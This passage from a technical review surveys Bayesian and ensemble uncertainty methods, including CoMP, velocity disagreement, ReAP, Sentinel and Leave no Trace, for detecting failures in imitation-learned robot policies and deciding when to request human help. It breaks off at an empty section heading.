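Demonstrations often form clusters. A set of landings might include tilts of up to 5 degrees and a few recoveries from tilts of 20 to 25 degrees, with nothing in between. The policy should be less certain at 12 degrees than at 3 or 22.

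*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that Bayesian layers that treat the weights as independent can be catastrophically overconfident in their predictions between separated groups of data. The usual tests miss this because they pick test points at random from the whole dataset, so nearly every test point has training data close by.

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) measured uncertainty along lines between two clusters, using networks with one hidden layer. Both Bayesian layers and dropout were often more confident between the clusters than at them. Exact inference for a closely related Gaussian process gave higher uncertainty in the gap, as expected, so the overconfidence comes from the approximations and not from the Bayesian approach.

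Researchers disagree about how far this applies to deeper networks. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* proves that they can represent the missing uncertainty, but also reports that slightly deeper ones still tended to be overconfident after training. *Liberty or Depth* (2020), however, shows uncertainty in the gap increasing as layers are added. Anyone who plans to use such a signal to trigger requests for help can check it by leaving a middle range of tilts out of training and seeing whether the signal rises there.

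### Policies that are sure and wrong

Sampled policies can share errors, as the Q-networks in an ensemble can, and so agree on a bad action. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) compared several ways to detect failures in robots that copy demonstrations. Detectors that computed scores from an already trained policy classified most runs as successes, because failed and successful runs had similar scores. Detectors with a separately trained score distinguished failed from successful runs better.

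Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, found a further problem when the ensemble and the acting policy are of different kinds. In their racing game, steering and throttle each range from −1 to 1. A Gaussian policy can sample values outside this range, which the program clips, while a Beta policy samples only within it. The ensemble consisted of five Gaussian policies even when the acting policy was Beta. The threshold was the 98th percentile of the ensemble's variance on the expert's data, so 2% of the expert's steps exceeded it.

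With a Beta policy driving, the variance often stayed below the threshold even when the car was scoring badly or had left the track. Petrazzini and Antonelo used the signal as a training reward, +1 below the threshold and −1 above it, and the Beta policy got +1 at nearly every step. They did not test requests for human help, and they trained each version only once. But a rule for requesting help based on the same signal and threshold would often have let the car continue without help after it had left the track.

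The formula for the signal may explain part of this. It multiplies the ensemble's covariance matrix Σ by the acting policy's action:

u(s, a) = aᵀ Σ a

Suppose the ensemble's variance is 0.04 for both steering and throttle, with no covariance. The signal is 0.04 if the policy steers fully to one side, but only 0.0004 if it steers by 0.1, although the ensemble disagrees just as much in both cases. The signal can therefore stay below the threshold in an unfamiliar state if the policy makes gentle movements. The Gaussian policy often sampled values beyond 1, which would raise the signal if the program computed it before clipping them.

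A threshold set on the expert's data should therefore be tested with the policy that will act. It also helps to compute disagreement from the ensemble alone, without multiplying it by the action.

### No knowledge of consequences

The central difference between the two signals is that only Q-value variance depends on rewards. If the penalty for crashing in Lunar Lander rose from 100 points to 10,000, a retrained DQN would have very different Q-values near the ground. A policy cloned from the same recordings as before would be exactly the same, and so would its uncertainty, because its training doesn't use rewards.

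A cloned policy can be equally unsure whether to fire the left engine high above the pad and just before touchdown. The mutual information is then the same in both states, even though a mistake high up is easy to correct and one near the ground may cause a crash. Menda and colleagues make a similar point about rules that allow a fixed deviation from the expert's action, which are too strict far from danger and too lax close to it.

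Uncertainty can still be indirectly related to danger. Kelly and colleagues argue that experts tend to avoid risky situations, so these are rare in the recordings and the policy's uncertainty is high in them. This is plausible for driving and consistent with the results above. It is less convincing where every demonstration has to pass through a dangerous phase. Every landing ends near the ground, for example, so the recordings contain plenty of such states, and the policy's uncertainty may be low in the phase where a small error does the most damage.

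Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, show that an agent can limit danger without measuring the consequences of its actions if it asks the expert often enough. Their Bayesian imitator underestimates the probability that the expert would take each action, and asks the expert with the probability left over. A simple way to do this is to use the lowest probability that any sampled network gives to each action. If two networks both give two actions probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), the minimums sum to 1 and the agent never asks. If they give (1, 0) and (0, 1), both minimums are zero and it always asks.

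They prove an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the expert in control, even as the imitator's requests to the expert quickly become rarer. If the expert seldom crashes, the imitator's risk of crashing is therefore bounded, even though it has no concept of a crash. The guarantee depends on proper Bayesian inference, which the approximations used in neural networks do not provide, and it does not protect against the expert's own mistakes.

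A more direct remedy is to estimate risk separately. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) does this by adding a predictor of success to the cloned policy, so the agent can ask for help when a state is either novel or risky.

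## Bayesian uncertainty in large pretrained robot policies

Robot policies in 2025 and 2026 still learn largely by copying demonstrations, but many are far larger than the cloned drivers described above. A typical one, a vision-language-action model, takes camera images, the robot's posture and a written instruction as input. A pretrained network turns these into features, and a smaller network, the action head, generates a chunk of upcoming actions, often 10 to 50. The robot carries out some of them, and then the model generates a new chunk.

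### Generating actions from noise

Many action heads use flow matching. Generation starts from a list of random numbers, as long as the action chunk, and moves this list step by step until it is a usable chunk. The network supplies the velocity u(x, t), the direction and speed of the movement, where x is the half-formed chunk and *t* runs from 0 to 1. With T steps, each update is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (1/T) u(xᵢ, tᵢ)

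During training, the program mixes a demonstrated chunk with random noise in a random proportion, and the network learns to predict the demonstration minus the noise. Different starting noise can lead to different chunks, so one policy can represent several good ways to grasp a cup without averaging them. The variety among these chunks mostly reflects variety in the demonstrations, so a monitor has to vary the network's weights to measure epistemic uncertainty.

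An ensemble can estimate uncertainty, but every member is another large model. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one copy of SmolVLA, a fairly small model with about 0.6 billion parameters, took 6.5 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Most users of a larger model can't repeat its full pretraining several times, so they need an uncertainty estimate from the single policy they already have.

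### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian over the weights, centred on their trained values, with covariance Σ equal to the inverse of the curvature of the loss. The Gaussian is narrow for a weight if changing it raises the loss steeply, because the data determine that weight closely, and wide if the loss stays almost flat, because many values fit about equally well.

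Calculating the full curvature of a large network takes too much computation, so Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues apply the method only to the last layer. In the policies they study, this layer is linear, meaning it multiplies a list of features by weights to get the velocity. The curvature then depends only on how strongly each feature and each combination of features occurred in the data, and on a constant from the prior.

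Suppose there are two features and the constant is 1. In the data, the squares of the first feature add up to 99 and the second feature is always zero. The variances of the two weights are then 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01 and 1/(0 + 1) = 1, so the velocity variance is 0.01 for an input with features (1, 0) and 1 for an input with features (0, 1).

The fit takes one pass through the data and leaves the policy's actions unchanged. For π0.5, which has 7.2 gigabytes of weights, it took 21 minutes on one A100. But because all the earlier layers stay fixed, the variance can stay low in an unfamiliar scene, as it can with ensemble heads that share layers.

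### How BayesDiff loses the uncertainty

The Laplace approximation gives the uncertainty of a single velocity, but the robot executes an action produced by integrating velocities over many steps. BayesDiff, an earlier method, updates a mean and a variance after each step. It was designed for diffusion models, which also generate their output from noise. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that when BayesDiff runs on a flow-matching policy, its total variance has an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. More steps make the integration more accurate but add no training data, so they should not make the policy look more certain.

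This happens because BayesDiff treats the weights as independent of the partly generated chunk, even though those weights produced it. In effect, it draws new weights at every step. Errors from independent draws partly cancel, and they cancel more as the number of steps grows. A real alternative policy would use one set of weights throughout, so if those weights push the arm too far left in the first step, they will probably do so in later steps too.

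For example, suppose the uncertain weights shift the velocity by a random amount with variance 1 at every step. If the weights are drawn once for the whole integration, each of the T steps adds 1/T of the same shift, so the final variance is 1 for any T. If the weights are redrawn at every step, the final variance is T × (1/T)² = 1/T, which is 0.1 for 10 steps and 0.01 for 100.

With 50 steps on three simulated tasks from the robomimic benchmark, BayesDiff recovered only 6% to 23% of the variance that 6,000 sampled last layers produced. It also distorted the ranking of observations by uncertainty, which a lower threshold cannot correct. It placed at most 40% of the most and least uncertain observations in the correct group, and which ones it placed correctly depended on the number of steps.

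### Coherent Moment Propagation

Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP) keeps track of the missing link. Alongside the covariance P of the half-formed chunk, it stores a matrix C, the covariance between the chunk and the weights. The procedure is:

1. The program draws the starting noise and sets P and C to zero, since the weights have not yet influenced anything.
2. It computes the velocity with the trained weights and moves the mean chunk one step.
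3. It works out two sensitivities: A, how a small change in the current chunk changes the next one, and B, how a small change in the weights does.
4. It updates the link, C′ = AC + BΣ.
5. It updates the spread, P′ = APAᵀ + ACBᵀ + BCᵀAᵀ + BΣBᵀ, using the old C.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the chunk is complete.

BayesDiff lacks the two middle terms in step 5. In the example above with T = 2, A is 1, B is 0.5 and Σ is 1. After the first step, P is 0.25 and C is 0.5. After the second, P is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, which is correct. Without C, it would be 0.5.

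The failure detection score is the total variance of the *sum* of the actions in the chunk. If the actions are small gripper movements, this roughly measures uncertainty about where the gripper will end up.

CoMP has two versions. One computes A from derivatives, which assumes that the network is nearly linear close to the mean chunk. The other passes test points near the mean through the network and measures how much the outputs spread. A chunk of 70 numbers needs 141 test points. The derivative version did worse in most of the tests below, which Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues attribute to the linear assumption.

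On robomimic, both versions came within 0.2% of the reference variance and placed 77% to 93% of the most and least uncertain observations correctly, regardless of the number of steps. This shows that CoMP accurately carries the last layer's uncertainty through the integration. The reference used the same Laplace approximation, so the test does not show whether that approximation describes the policy's real uncertainty.

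### Vague instructions

A useful uncertainty signal should respond when the robot gets an instruction it may misunderstand. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tabletop tasks with three wordings each. In one task, the specific wording named a yellow banana and a red bowl on the table, while the vague one asked only for the fruit to go in the bowl. They changed only the wording and measured π0.5's uncertainty at its first decision.

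Uncertainty barely changed as the wording became vaguer, with CoMP or any other method tested. This is probably because the last layer's features keep only the information needed to predict a velocity, and much of the instruction is lost by that layer. Adding averaged image and language features from earlier in the network to the last layer's input made uncertainty rise with vagueness for every method except one, whose uncertainty was already at its maximum. The weights on the added features are set to zero, so the actions stay the same, but the Laplace approximation treats these weights as uncertain too.

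The fit used successful runs with the specific wording, along with other robot data, so some of the rise in uncertainty may reflect unfamiliar phrasing instead of real ambiguity. The difference matters for a rule for requesting help, because a person can resolve an ambiguous instruction with a few words but has nothing to add to a clear one that is merely phrased differently.

### Detecting failures with CoMP

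The main test was whether the score predicts failure. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues moved the gripper away from its usual starting position in the three robomimic tasks, and moved the object as well in two of them. They also chose nine simulated household tasks from LIBERO-90 that the policy completed 30% to 70% of the time. The monitor flagged a run when the average score over the last five decisions exceeded a conformal threshold set from 20 successful runs per task.

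The reported balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a monitor flags and the share of successes it leaves alone, so a monitor that flags runs at random scores 0.5. Time-weighted accuracy is similar but gives less credit for failures flagged later in the run.

On LIBERO-90, the test-point version of CoMP had a balanced accuracy of 0.794 and a time-weighted accuracy of 0.643, the best of the seven methods that work from a single trained policy. BayesDiff reached a balanced accuracy of 0.664 with the same added features. When CoMP caught a failure, its first alarm came on average 47% of the way through the maximum length of a run. Together, these figures imply that CoMP flagged roughly 64% of the failures and 5% of the successes, so more than a third of the failures would have occurred without a request for human help.

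On robomimic, CoMP reached 0.773, about the same as the best other single-policy method. Ensembles of just two separately trained policies did better, at 0.825 and 0.831 depending on the disagreement score. Even 225 sampled last layers reached only 0.772. Separately trained policies can differ in their earlier layers as well as the last, which probably explains much of the gap. The LIBERO-90 test, which used a far larger policy, did not include trained ensembles.

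CoMP is also slow. It took 1.85 seconds per decision for π0.5 on an A100, and 3.38 seconds for SmolVLA, which generates longer chunks. Even the fastest single-policy method took half a second. A robot would have to pause before every chunk or start moving before the score was ready.

The delay matters less before deployment, when the score can help choose which demonstrations to train on. Across ten tasks, SmolVLA's success rate was on average 3.5 percentage points higher when its training demonstrations were chosen with CoMP rather than at random. In the same test, BayesDiff's vanishing variance hurt its choices, which beat random choice by 2.7 points with 10 integration steps but did 2.9 points worse with 50.

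### Disagreement between velocities

Since trained ensembles work better, another approach is to make them cheaper. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, take one pretrained policy and fine-tune it twice on the same data in different random orders. They then compare the two copies as follows:

1. The first copy generates a chunk from random noise.
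2. At each step along the way, both copies compute a velocity for the same half-formed chunk.
3. The program squares the difference between the two velocities and multiplies it by s/(1 − s), where *s* is the integration time from 0 to 1.
4. It averages the results over the steps, over both copies' paths and over several samples of starting noise.

The factor s/(1 − s) is 1 halfway through and 9 at *s* = 0.9, so late disagreement counts most. Little noise remains by then, so a difference in velocity points to a real difference in the action. Römer and colleagues prove that with exact velocity fields, the weighted difference along one copy's path adds up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average divergence between copies is an upper bound on an ensemble estimate of the mutual information described in the previous section.

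Comparing velocities is less simple than comparing finished actions, but it should avoid counting chance differences as uncertainty. Two copies that have learned the same two good grasps can pick different ones by chance, but they should compute the same velocity when given the same half-formed chunk. Their velocities will still differ if each copy has learned only one of the grasps. For SmolVLA, the rank correlation between a task's uncertainty and its failure rate was 0.71 for velocity disagreement and 0.50 for the distance between finished actions.

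Velocity disagreement detected failures with an average balanced accuracy of 72% across two simulated benchmarks and a real robot arm, 8 points above the next best method. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that check only whether the observation looks unfamiliar. Its lead in time-weighted accuracy was small (0.60 compared with 0.58 for one of the other methods), so its advantage lies more in raising correct alarms than in raising them early.

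The table gives the results for the real robot, where the researchers added unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan to the background.

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned copies | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two copies | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two copies, compared once on a single noise sample | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy and a version with randomly perturbed weights | 68% | 29 ms |

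The last version needs no second round of training and loses only 5 points compared with two full copies. None of the versions is likely to reveal errors from pretraining, because every copy inherits them.

Römer and colleagues also use the score to request demonstrations before deployment. The program gives priority to tasks with high average uncertainty and, within a task, selects the most uncertain starting scene for a demonstration. With 150 demonstrations for three real tasks, the average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative.

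### Early alarms that are mostly false

Uncertainty about actions can rise before anything visibly goes wrong, which should give a person more time to respond. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of this uncertainty with monitors that check the camera image. Their own monitor, also called ReAP, learns from both successful and failed runs. One part estimates the risk in the current image. The other predicts how the image features will change if the robot carries out the proposed actions, then estimates the risk from those predicted features. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk is above its threshold.

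The table shows some results for π0, a flow-matching policy, on ten simulated household tasks. The time of the first alarm is a fraction of the run, and a missed failure counts as 1.

| Monitor | What it measures | Balanced accuracy | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | The policy's training loss on its own actions | 0.531 | 0.16 |
| STAC | Inconsistency between successive action chunks | 0.578 | 0.24 |
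| ACCEL | Uncertainty along the flow-matching path | 0.777 | 0.52 |
| RND | Unfamiliarity of the camera image | 0.874 | 0.41 |
| ReAP | Risk now and after the proposed actions | 0.865 | 0.40 |

Diff-DAgger's time-weighted accuracy of 0.454, combined with the other two figures, implies that it raised an alarm in about 93% of the *successful* runs. Its early alarms therefore don't show that it detects failures well, since a monitor that always raised an alarm at the start would be even earlier. ACCEL was the most accurate of the three action-based signals but also the slowest. Liu and colleagues did not test CoMP or velocity disagreement, so their results don't show how those methods would compare.

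Predicting the effect of the proposed actions helped. In tests with another policy, the balanced accuracy of ReAP's predictor was 0.764, but it fell to 0.603 when the predictor was retrained with every action set to zero. A cloned policy's uncertainty doesn't include a prediction of what its actions will do. ReAP's predictor is also much faster than CoMP, adding 14 milliseconds per decision in a timing test. Its main drawback is that someone has to collect failed runs for training.

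### Harmless anomalies

Image-based monitors can raise false alarms because many unusual events, such as a person walking past in the background or a few stray screws on the workbench, don't threaten the task. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a monitor designed to separate such events from real failures. FIDeL first compares the current camera image with stored demonstrations and marks the regions that differ too much. A vision-language model then receives the image, the closest expert image, a heat map of the differences and a task description, and classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

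The researchers measured the effect on a soldering task with a cloned policy in control. When they counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal images that the detector correctly left unflagged fell by 23%. With the vision-language filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of the failure images, but it also flagged 25.2% of the images that showed no failure. The filter also discarded a few real failures.

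Uncertainty about actions should suffer less from this problem. Fruit in the background makes the image unusual, but it causes no disagreement if both copies of a policy still choose the same movement. This is consistent with velocity disagreement not flagging 81% of successful runs. The image features that made CoMP respond to language could bring some of the problem back. On LIBERO-90, they raised CoMP's balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.783 to 0.794. But when Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues computed velocity disagreement from sampled last layers, the same features lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.757 to 0.613.

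### Steady failures

A robot can also fail without hesitating. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) divides failures into two kinds. In an erratic failure, the policy switches between conflicting plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. In a task-progression failure, the policy behaves consistently but doesn't advance the task, because it stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place.

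Agia's monitor, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each kind of failure. STAC, the consistency check in the table above, detects erratic failures. Successive action chunks overlap in time. At each decision, STAC samples many chunks, measures how much the predictions for the overlapping period have changed since the previous decision, and adds up these changes over the run. For steady failures, a vision-language model receives a video of the run so far, the task description and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress.

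In simulated tests with mostly steady failures, STAC alone caught 44% of them. Adding the video model raised this to 93%, but the false alarm rate also rose by 7%. The video model is slow; in Agia's tests, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond. That may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled but not for one about to hit something. In a small test on a real robot pushing a chair, the two detectors together caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

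STAC measures consistency over time, not uncertainty about weights, so the 44% does not carry over directly to the Bayesian signals. But those signals should also miss failures in which the networks agree on a wrong plan. Results from surgical robotics are consistent with this. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared disagreement among three cloned policies with a world model, a network that learns how the camera image normally changes after the robot's commands. At the same false alarm rate of 2.5%, disagreement caught 32.2% of 320 failures, and the world model caught 95.6% using the robot's wrist camera.

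Disagreement caught 19 of 20 runs in which the robot dropped the needle but none of the 20 in which the needle slipped in its grip. It also caught only 2 of 20 failures that began with the needle in an unusual position, where epistemic uncertainty should be high. The score may be partly responsible, because it tracked changes in disagreement and could miss disagreement that was high from the start. The researchers also caused 230 of the failures deliberately, some in ways that a policy's outputs can hardly reveal, such as freezing the camera image. The world model depended heavily on its view of the instrument, and with a fixed camera further away it caught only 46.2% of the failures.

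## How well value-network uncertainty predicts danger

Researchers have tested value-network uncertainty as a warning of danger mostly in small simulated tasks. Some put agents in states unlike those in training and checked whether uncertainty rose, while others let agents fail and checked whether it had risen beforehand. A rule for asking a human for help only works if uncertainty rises before a failure, but unfamiliar states are easier to produce than failures, so much of the evidence is about whether uncertainty detects unfamiliar states.

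### Lava on a new map

The Oxford research group OATML (2019) trained DQNs on a limited number of small grid maps and tested them on new ones. Each agent had to uncover the map, find its way around walls and reach a goal without stepping into lava. Agents that performed perfectly on the training maps could still walk into lava on the new ones.

Two simple changes made this rarer. The first was to train nine networks and take the action with the highest average Q-value. Suppose eight networks assign a step into lava a value of −1, the ninth wrongly assigns it 0.9, and all nine assign a safe step 0.5. An agent using only the ninth network would step into the lava, but the average for that step is −0.79, so an agent using all nine takes the safe step. The second was to add a "blocker", a separate classifier that estimates how likely an action is to be catastrophic and vetoes it if that estimate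 is above 50%. These changes reduced catastrophes even when the agent had trained on few maps, and the agent solved as many new maps as it did without them.

Averaging the networks removes accidental errors without involving a person. OATML then used a harder game, where averaging failed, to test whether the networks' disagreement could still be used as a warning of danger.

### Combining the level and the spread

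The game was CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps through generated levels and can fall into lava. OATML trained five agents with PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly. PPO also trains a value function V(s), which predicts the return from a state without singling out an action. If μ is the mean of the five agents' values for a state and σ is their standard deviation, the alarm signal is

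U = αμ + βσ

The constants α and β set how much each part counts. For U to rise with danger, α should be negative and β positive. The table uses α = −1, β = 2 and an alarm threshold of −2.

| State | μ | σ | U | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | 8 | 0.5 | −7 | No |
| Familiar and dangerous | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar | 8 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

An alarm based only on σ would miss the second state, and one based only on μ would miss the third.

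OATML ran the agents once on each of 1,000 new levels and measured how well U separated the moments just before a catastrophe from all others. One version of the test counted moments within one step of the catastrophe, and another counted those within ten steps. For agents trained on only 10 levels, including σ clearly improved the one-step prediction. It helped less with the ten-step window, and less again for agents trained on 200 levels.

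The effect of more training is plausible. After 200 levels, the networks have trained on most kinds of hazard and probably give similar values for them, so their disagreement helps less in predicting danger. This makes σ most useful for an agent with little training, which few people would want to deploy. OATML also compared several settings of α and β on the same test runs, so anyone who picks the best curve afterwards will overestimate how well the alarm works on new levels.

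### When the mistake comes before the harm

A jump in CoinRun can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent cannot steer in mid-air. Prediction was most accurate one step before the lava, but an alarm at that point comes about four steps too late to prevent the fall. The ten-step window includes several steps before the jump, when a person could still help, but prediction was much worse over that window.

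Part of the problem is that the outcome is not yet determined before the jump. Suppose the agent reaches the same ledge at the same speed in 100 runs and jumps too short in 10 of them. The state before the jump is the same in every run, so any signal computed from it is also the same. An alarm at that point would be false in 90 runs. Once the agent is in the air, the signal can separate good jumps from bad ones because their states differ. More networks or better training cannot remove this limit, because the information does not exist until the agent chooses its action.

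A signal that includes the proposed action can predict danger better. PPO's value function averages over the policy's possible next actions, so it doesn't distinguish a fatal jump from a good one until the agent leaves the ground. A Q-value for the fatal jump could be low while the agent is still on the ledge.

Delay may also explain why averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun. OATML suspects that combining several agents makes successive actions less coherent. In a gridworld, each step works independently of the last, but a jump depends on the run-up, so an agent that switches actions halfway through may land short.

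### Refusing a step that cannot be undone

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to check each action before a robot takes it. The robot learns two policies together, a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that brings the robot back to its starting state. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the reset policy's Q-value for an action is roughly the probability that the robot can still get back after taking it.

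If this Q-value is below a threshold, Q_min, the robot does not take the action, and the reset policy takes control. A person has to step in only when the resets fail too, for instance because the robot has gone over a cliff. Eysenbach and colleagues call this intervention a hard reset, and they aimed to need as few as possible.

The check acts early enough to prevent delayed dangers because it rejects the jump before the robot can fall. But the robot first has to learn which actions are irreversible. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

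They trained an ensemble of reset Q-functions and compared three ways to interpret its value estimates. The table shows each method applied to an action for which five networks give estimates of 60, 50, 40, 20 and 5.

| Rule | Value compared with Q_min | Abort if Q_min = 10? | Abort if Q_min = 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Highest, 60 | No | No |
| Realist | Average, 35 | No | Yes |
| Pessimistic | Lowest, 5 | Yes | Yes |

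The pessimistic rule also combines level and spread. If the networks' values follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below. The rule therefore behaves roughly like an alarm on μ − 1.16σ with five networks and on μ − 1.87σ with 20. It becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows, which a designer may not intend.

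In a gridworld, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and agents with the other two rules failed to solve the task when Q_min was high. On simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference to the number of hard resets or the final performance. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that ensembles help mainly by giving less biased estimates in new states. When they varied the ensemble from 1 to 50 networks on a puck-pushing task, the single network failed to learn and still needed many hard resets, while larger ensembles needed slightly fewer.

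The threshold, Q_min, had a clearer effect. In a small gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening training. In the pushing task, where values range from 0 to 100, raising Q_min to 80 cut hard resets by 33% with almost no loss of reward.

These experiments count hard resets, so they do not directly measure how many aborts were unnecessary. The robots were also still learning, and too much caution hinders learning because a robot that keeps aborting never finds the goal. A finished agent has no need to explore, so the main drawback of a pessimistic rule would be extra requests to the human.

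### Uncertainty at an intersection

Hoel and colleagues tested their ten networks with random priors in a simulation where a car had to cross traffic. The car brakes if the ratio of standard deviation to mean is above 0.2 for every action. They trained the agent five times from different starting weights and tested it on 100 fixed episodes.

Without the threshold, the trained agent still collided occasionally in ordinary traffic. In one case, it did not brake early enough to avoid a collision. The ratio rose sharply while the agent was making the wrong choices, and with the threshold in place, the car braked in time. The threshold prevented every collision in the ordinary test episodes.

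Hoel and colleagues then raised the speed of the other cars to as much as 20 metres per second, from target speeds of 8 to 12 in training. The threshold prevented most of the resulting collisions, and the car fell back on braking in more episodes as the traffic got faster. In one example, a car approached at 20 metres per second and the agent predicted that it would cross ahead of it. The ratio exceeded 0.2 for every action just as the agent reached the area where it had to brake to be able to stop.

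This is the best evidence here that disagreement can rise early enough to matter. However, the ordinary episodes contained few collisions, and the researchers chose the 0.2 threshold after looking at readings from the same kind of episode. The emergency braking could also be twice as hard as normal braking, so part of the benefit may come from the stronger braking.

The ratio of standard deviation to mean rises when the standard deviation grows, but also when the mean falls. The car earned 1 for crossing and −1 for a collision, so its Q-values were close to 1 when the networks predicted a safe crossing and lower when they did not. If the standard deviation stays at 0.04 while the mean falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the ratio rises from about 0.04 to 0.2. Some of the rise before a collision may therefore come from a falling mean rather than from more disagreement among the networks.

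### Random numbers as test states

Charpentier and colleagues tested whether epistemic uncertainty can distinguish strange states from ordinary ones. They equipped DQNs with dropout, an 80-network ensemble, deep kernel learning or an evidential network, and trained each on CartPole, Lunar Lander and Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip up to a given height. At test time, they replaced the state with random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, drawn afresh at every step. They then computed the AUROC for using epistemic uncertainty to tell these noise states from ordinary ones. They repeated this for 20 stages of training and five random seeds.

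Deep kernel learning and the evidential network scored very high, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. On CartPole, ensembles of 10 to 80 networks gave similar results, so the ensemble's poor scores did not come from having too few networks.

This failure is striking because the noise states are easy to recognise. CartPole ends an episode when the pole tilts more than 15 degrees, and about four-fifths of the noise states exceed that angle. In Lunar Lander, two of the eight numbers indicate whether the legs touch the ground and are always 0 or 1, but a noise state might have 0.37 and −1.2 in their place. A few lines of code that check the range of each number would detect most of these states without a neural network.

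For the same reason, the high scores of the other two methods are weak evidence that they can predict danger. The scores show that these methods can detect nonsensical inputs, such as the output of a broken sensor, but a lander descending too fast still produces plausible inputs.

Charpentier and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with disturbances of increasing strength. They multiplied the observed state by a random factor, replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, or changed physical constants such as gravity. Stronger disturbances of the state or the actions lowered every agent's rewards. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network consistently became more uncertain when the state was disturbed, and they also detected most of the other disturbances.

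Disturbed actions were the hardest to detect. This makes sense because the Q-network receives the state before the action goes wrong. If an engine sometimes fires at random, nothing in the current state reveals it, and the uncertainty can rise only after the lander has drifted into an unusual state.

### Why other researchers found that ensembles work

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles. The agent had to travel from a random position in the left half of a 12-by-4 grid to a random target in the right half. For the test, the agent started in the right half and the target was in the left.

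One experiment compared dropout with an ensemble of ten heads on shared layers, with and without random priors. Both ensembles gave higher uncertainty on the mirrored map than on the original throughout 10,000 training episodes, and the priors widened the gap. With dropout, the mirrored map sometimes had higher uncertainty early in training, but later the original map did. Letting the network learn its own dropout rates did not solve this.

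*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) reports the same group's tests in two environments that could be modified by increasing amounts. One was a gridworld and the other was based on Lunar Lander, as *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. Ensembles detected the modified environments reliably, and their accuracy rose with the size of the change. Ensembles with random priors did best in both environments, while dropout failed again.

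| Test | Unfamiliar states | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charpentier and colleagues | Random numbers | Poor | Poor |
| Sedlmeier and colleagues, 2019 | Start and target areas swapped | Good | Unreliable |
| Sedlmeier and colleagues, 2020 | Modified versions of the task | Good, better for larger changes | Poor |

The groups agree about dropout but disagree about ensembles, probably in large part because they used different test states. The gridworld agent receives the map as separate layers for the agent, the target and the walls. The target was never on the left in training, so the target-layer inputs for those positions were always zero and their weights kept their random starting values. On the mirrored map, these weights affect the network for the first time and produce an internal pattern that the heads were never trained on, so their estimates differ. In CartPole and Lunar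 Lander, every input varies during training, so a noise state uses only trained weights, and the networks may extrapolate from their training in similar ways and give similar estimates.

The ensembles also differed. Sedlmeier and colleagues trained each head on a random part of the data, about a fifth in the 2019 experiment, which makes the heads more diverse. Charpentier and colleagues trained their networks independently and added no random priors.

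The 2019 results are also averages over whole episodes, which distinguish familiar from unfamiliar environments more easily than single states do. If the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1 in both environments and a mean 0.5 higher in the unfamiliar one, the AUROC is 0.64 for single states and 0.96 for averages over 25 independent states. A request rule has to react to one state, or at most a few, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

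The 2020 paper also proposes a threshold of one standard deviation above the average uncertainty in the training data. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, about 16% of familiar states exceed this threshold, which would mean about 32 false alarms in a 200-step run. That may be acceptable for classifying whole environments, but it is far too many when each alarm is a request to a person.

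Ensemble uncertainty does not always rise in response to realistic changes either. The 2021 benchmark paper describes an agent that combined dropout with bootstrapping and handled new kinds of obstacle better than an agent without uncertainty estimates, but its uncertainty did not rise significantly in the new scenarios.

### Strange but safe, ordinary but dangerous

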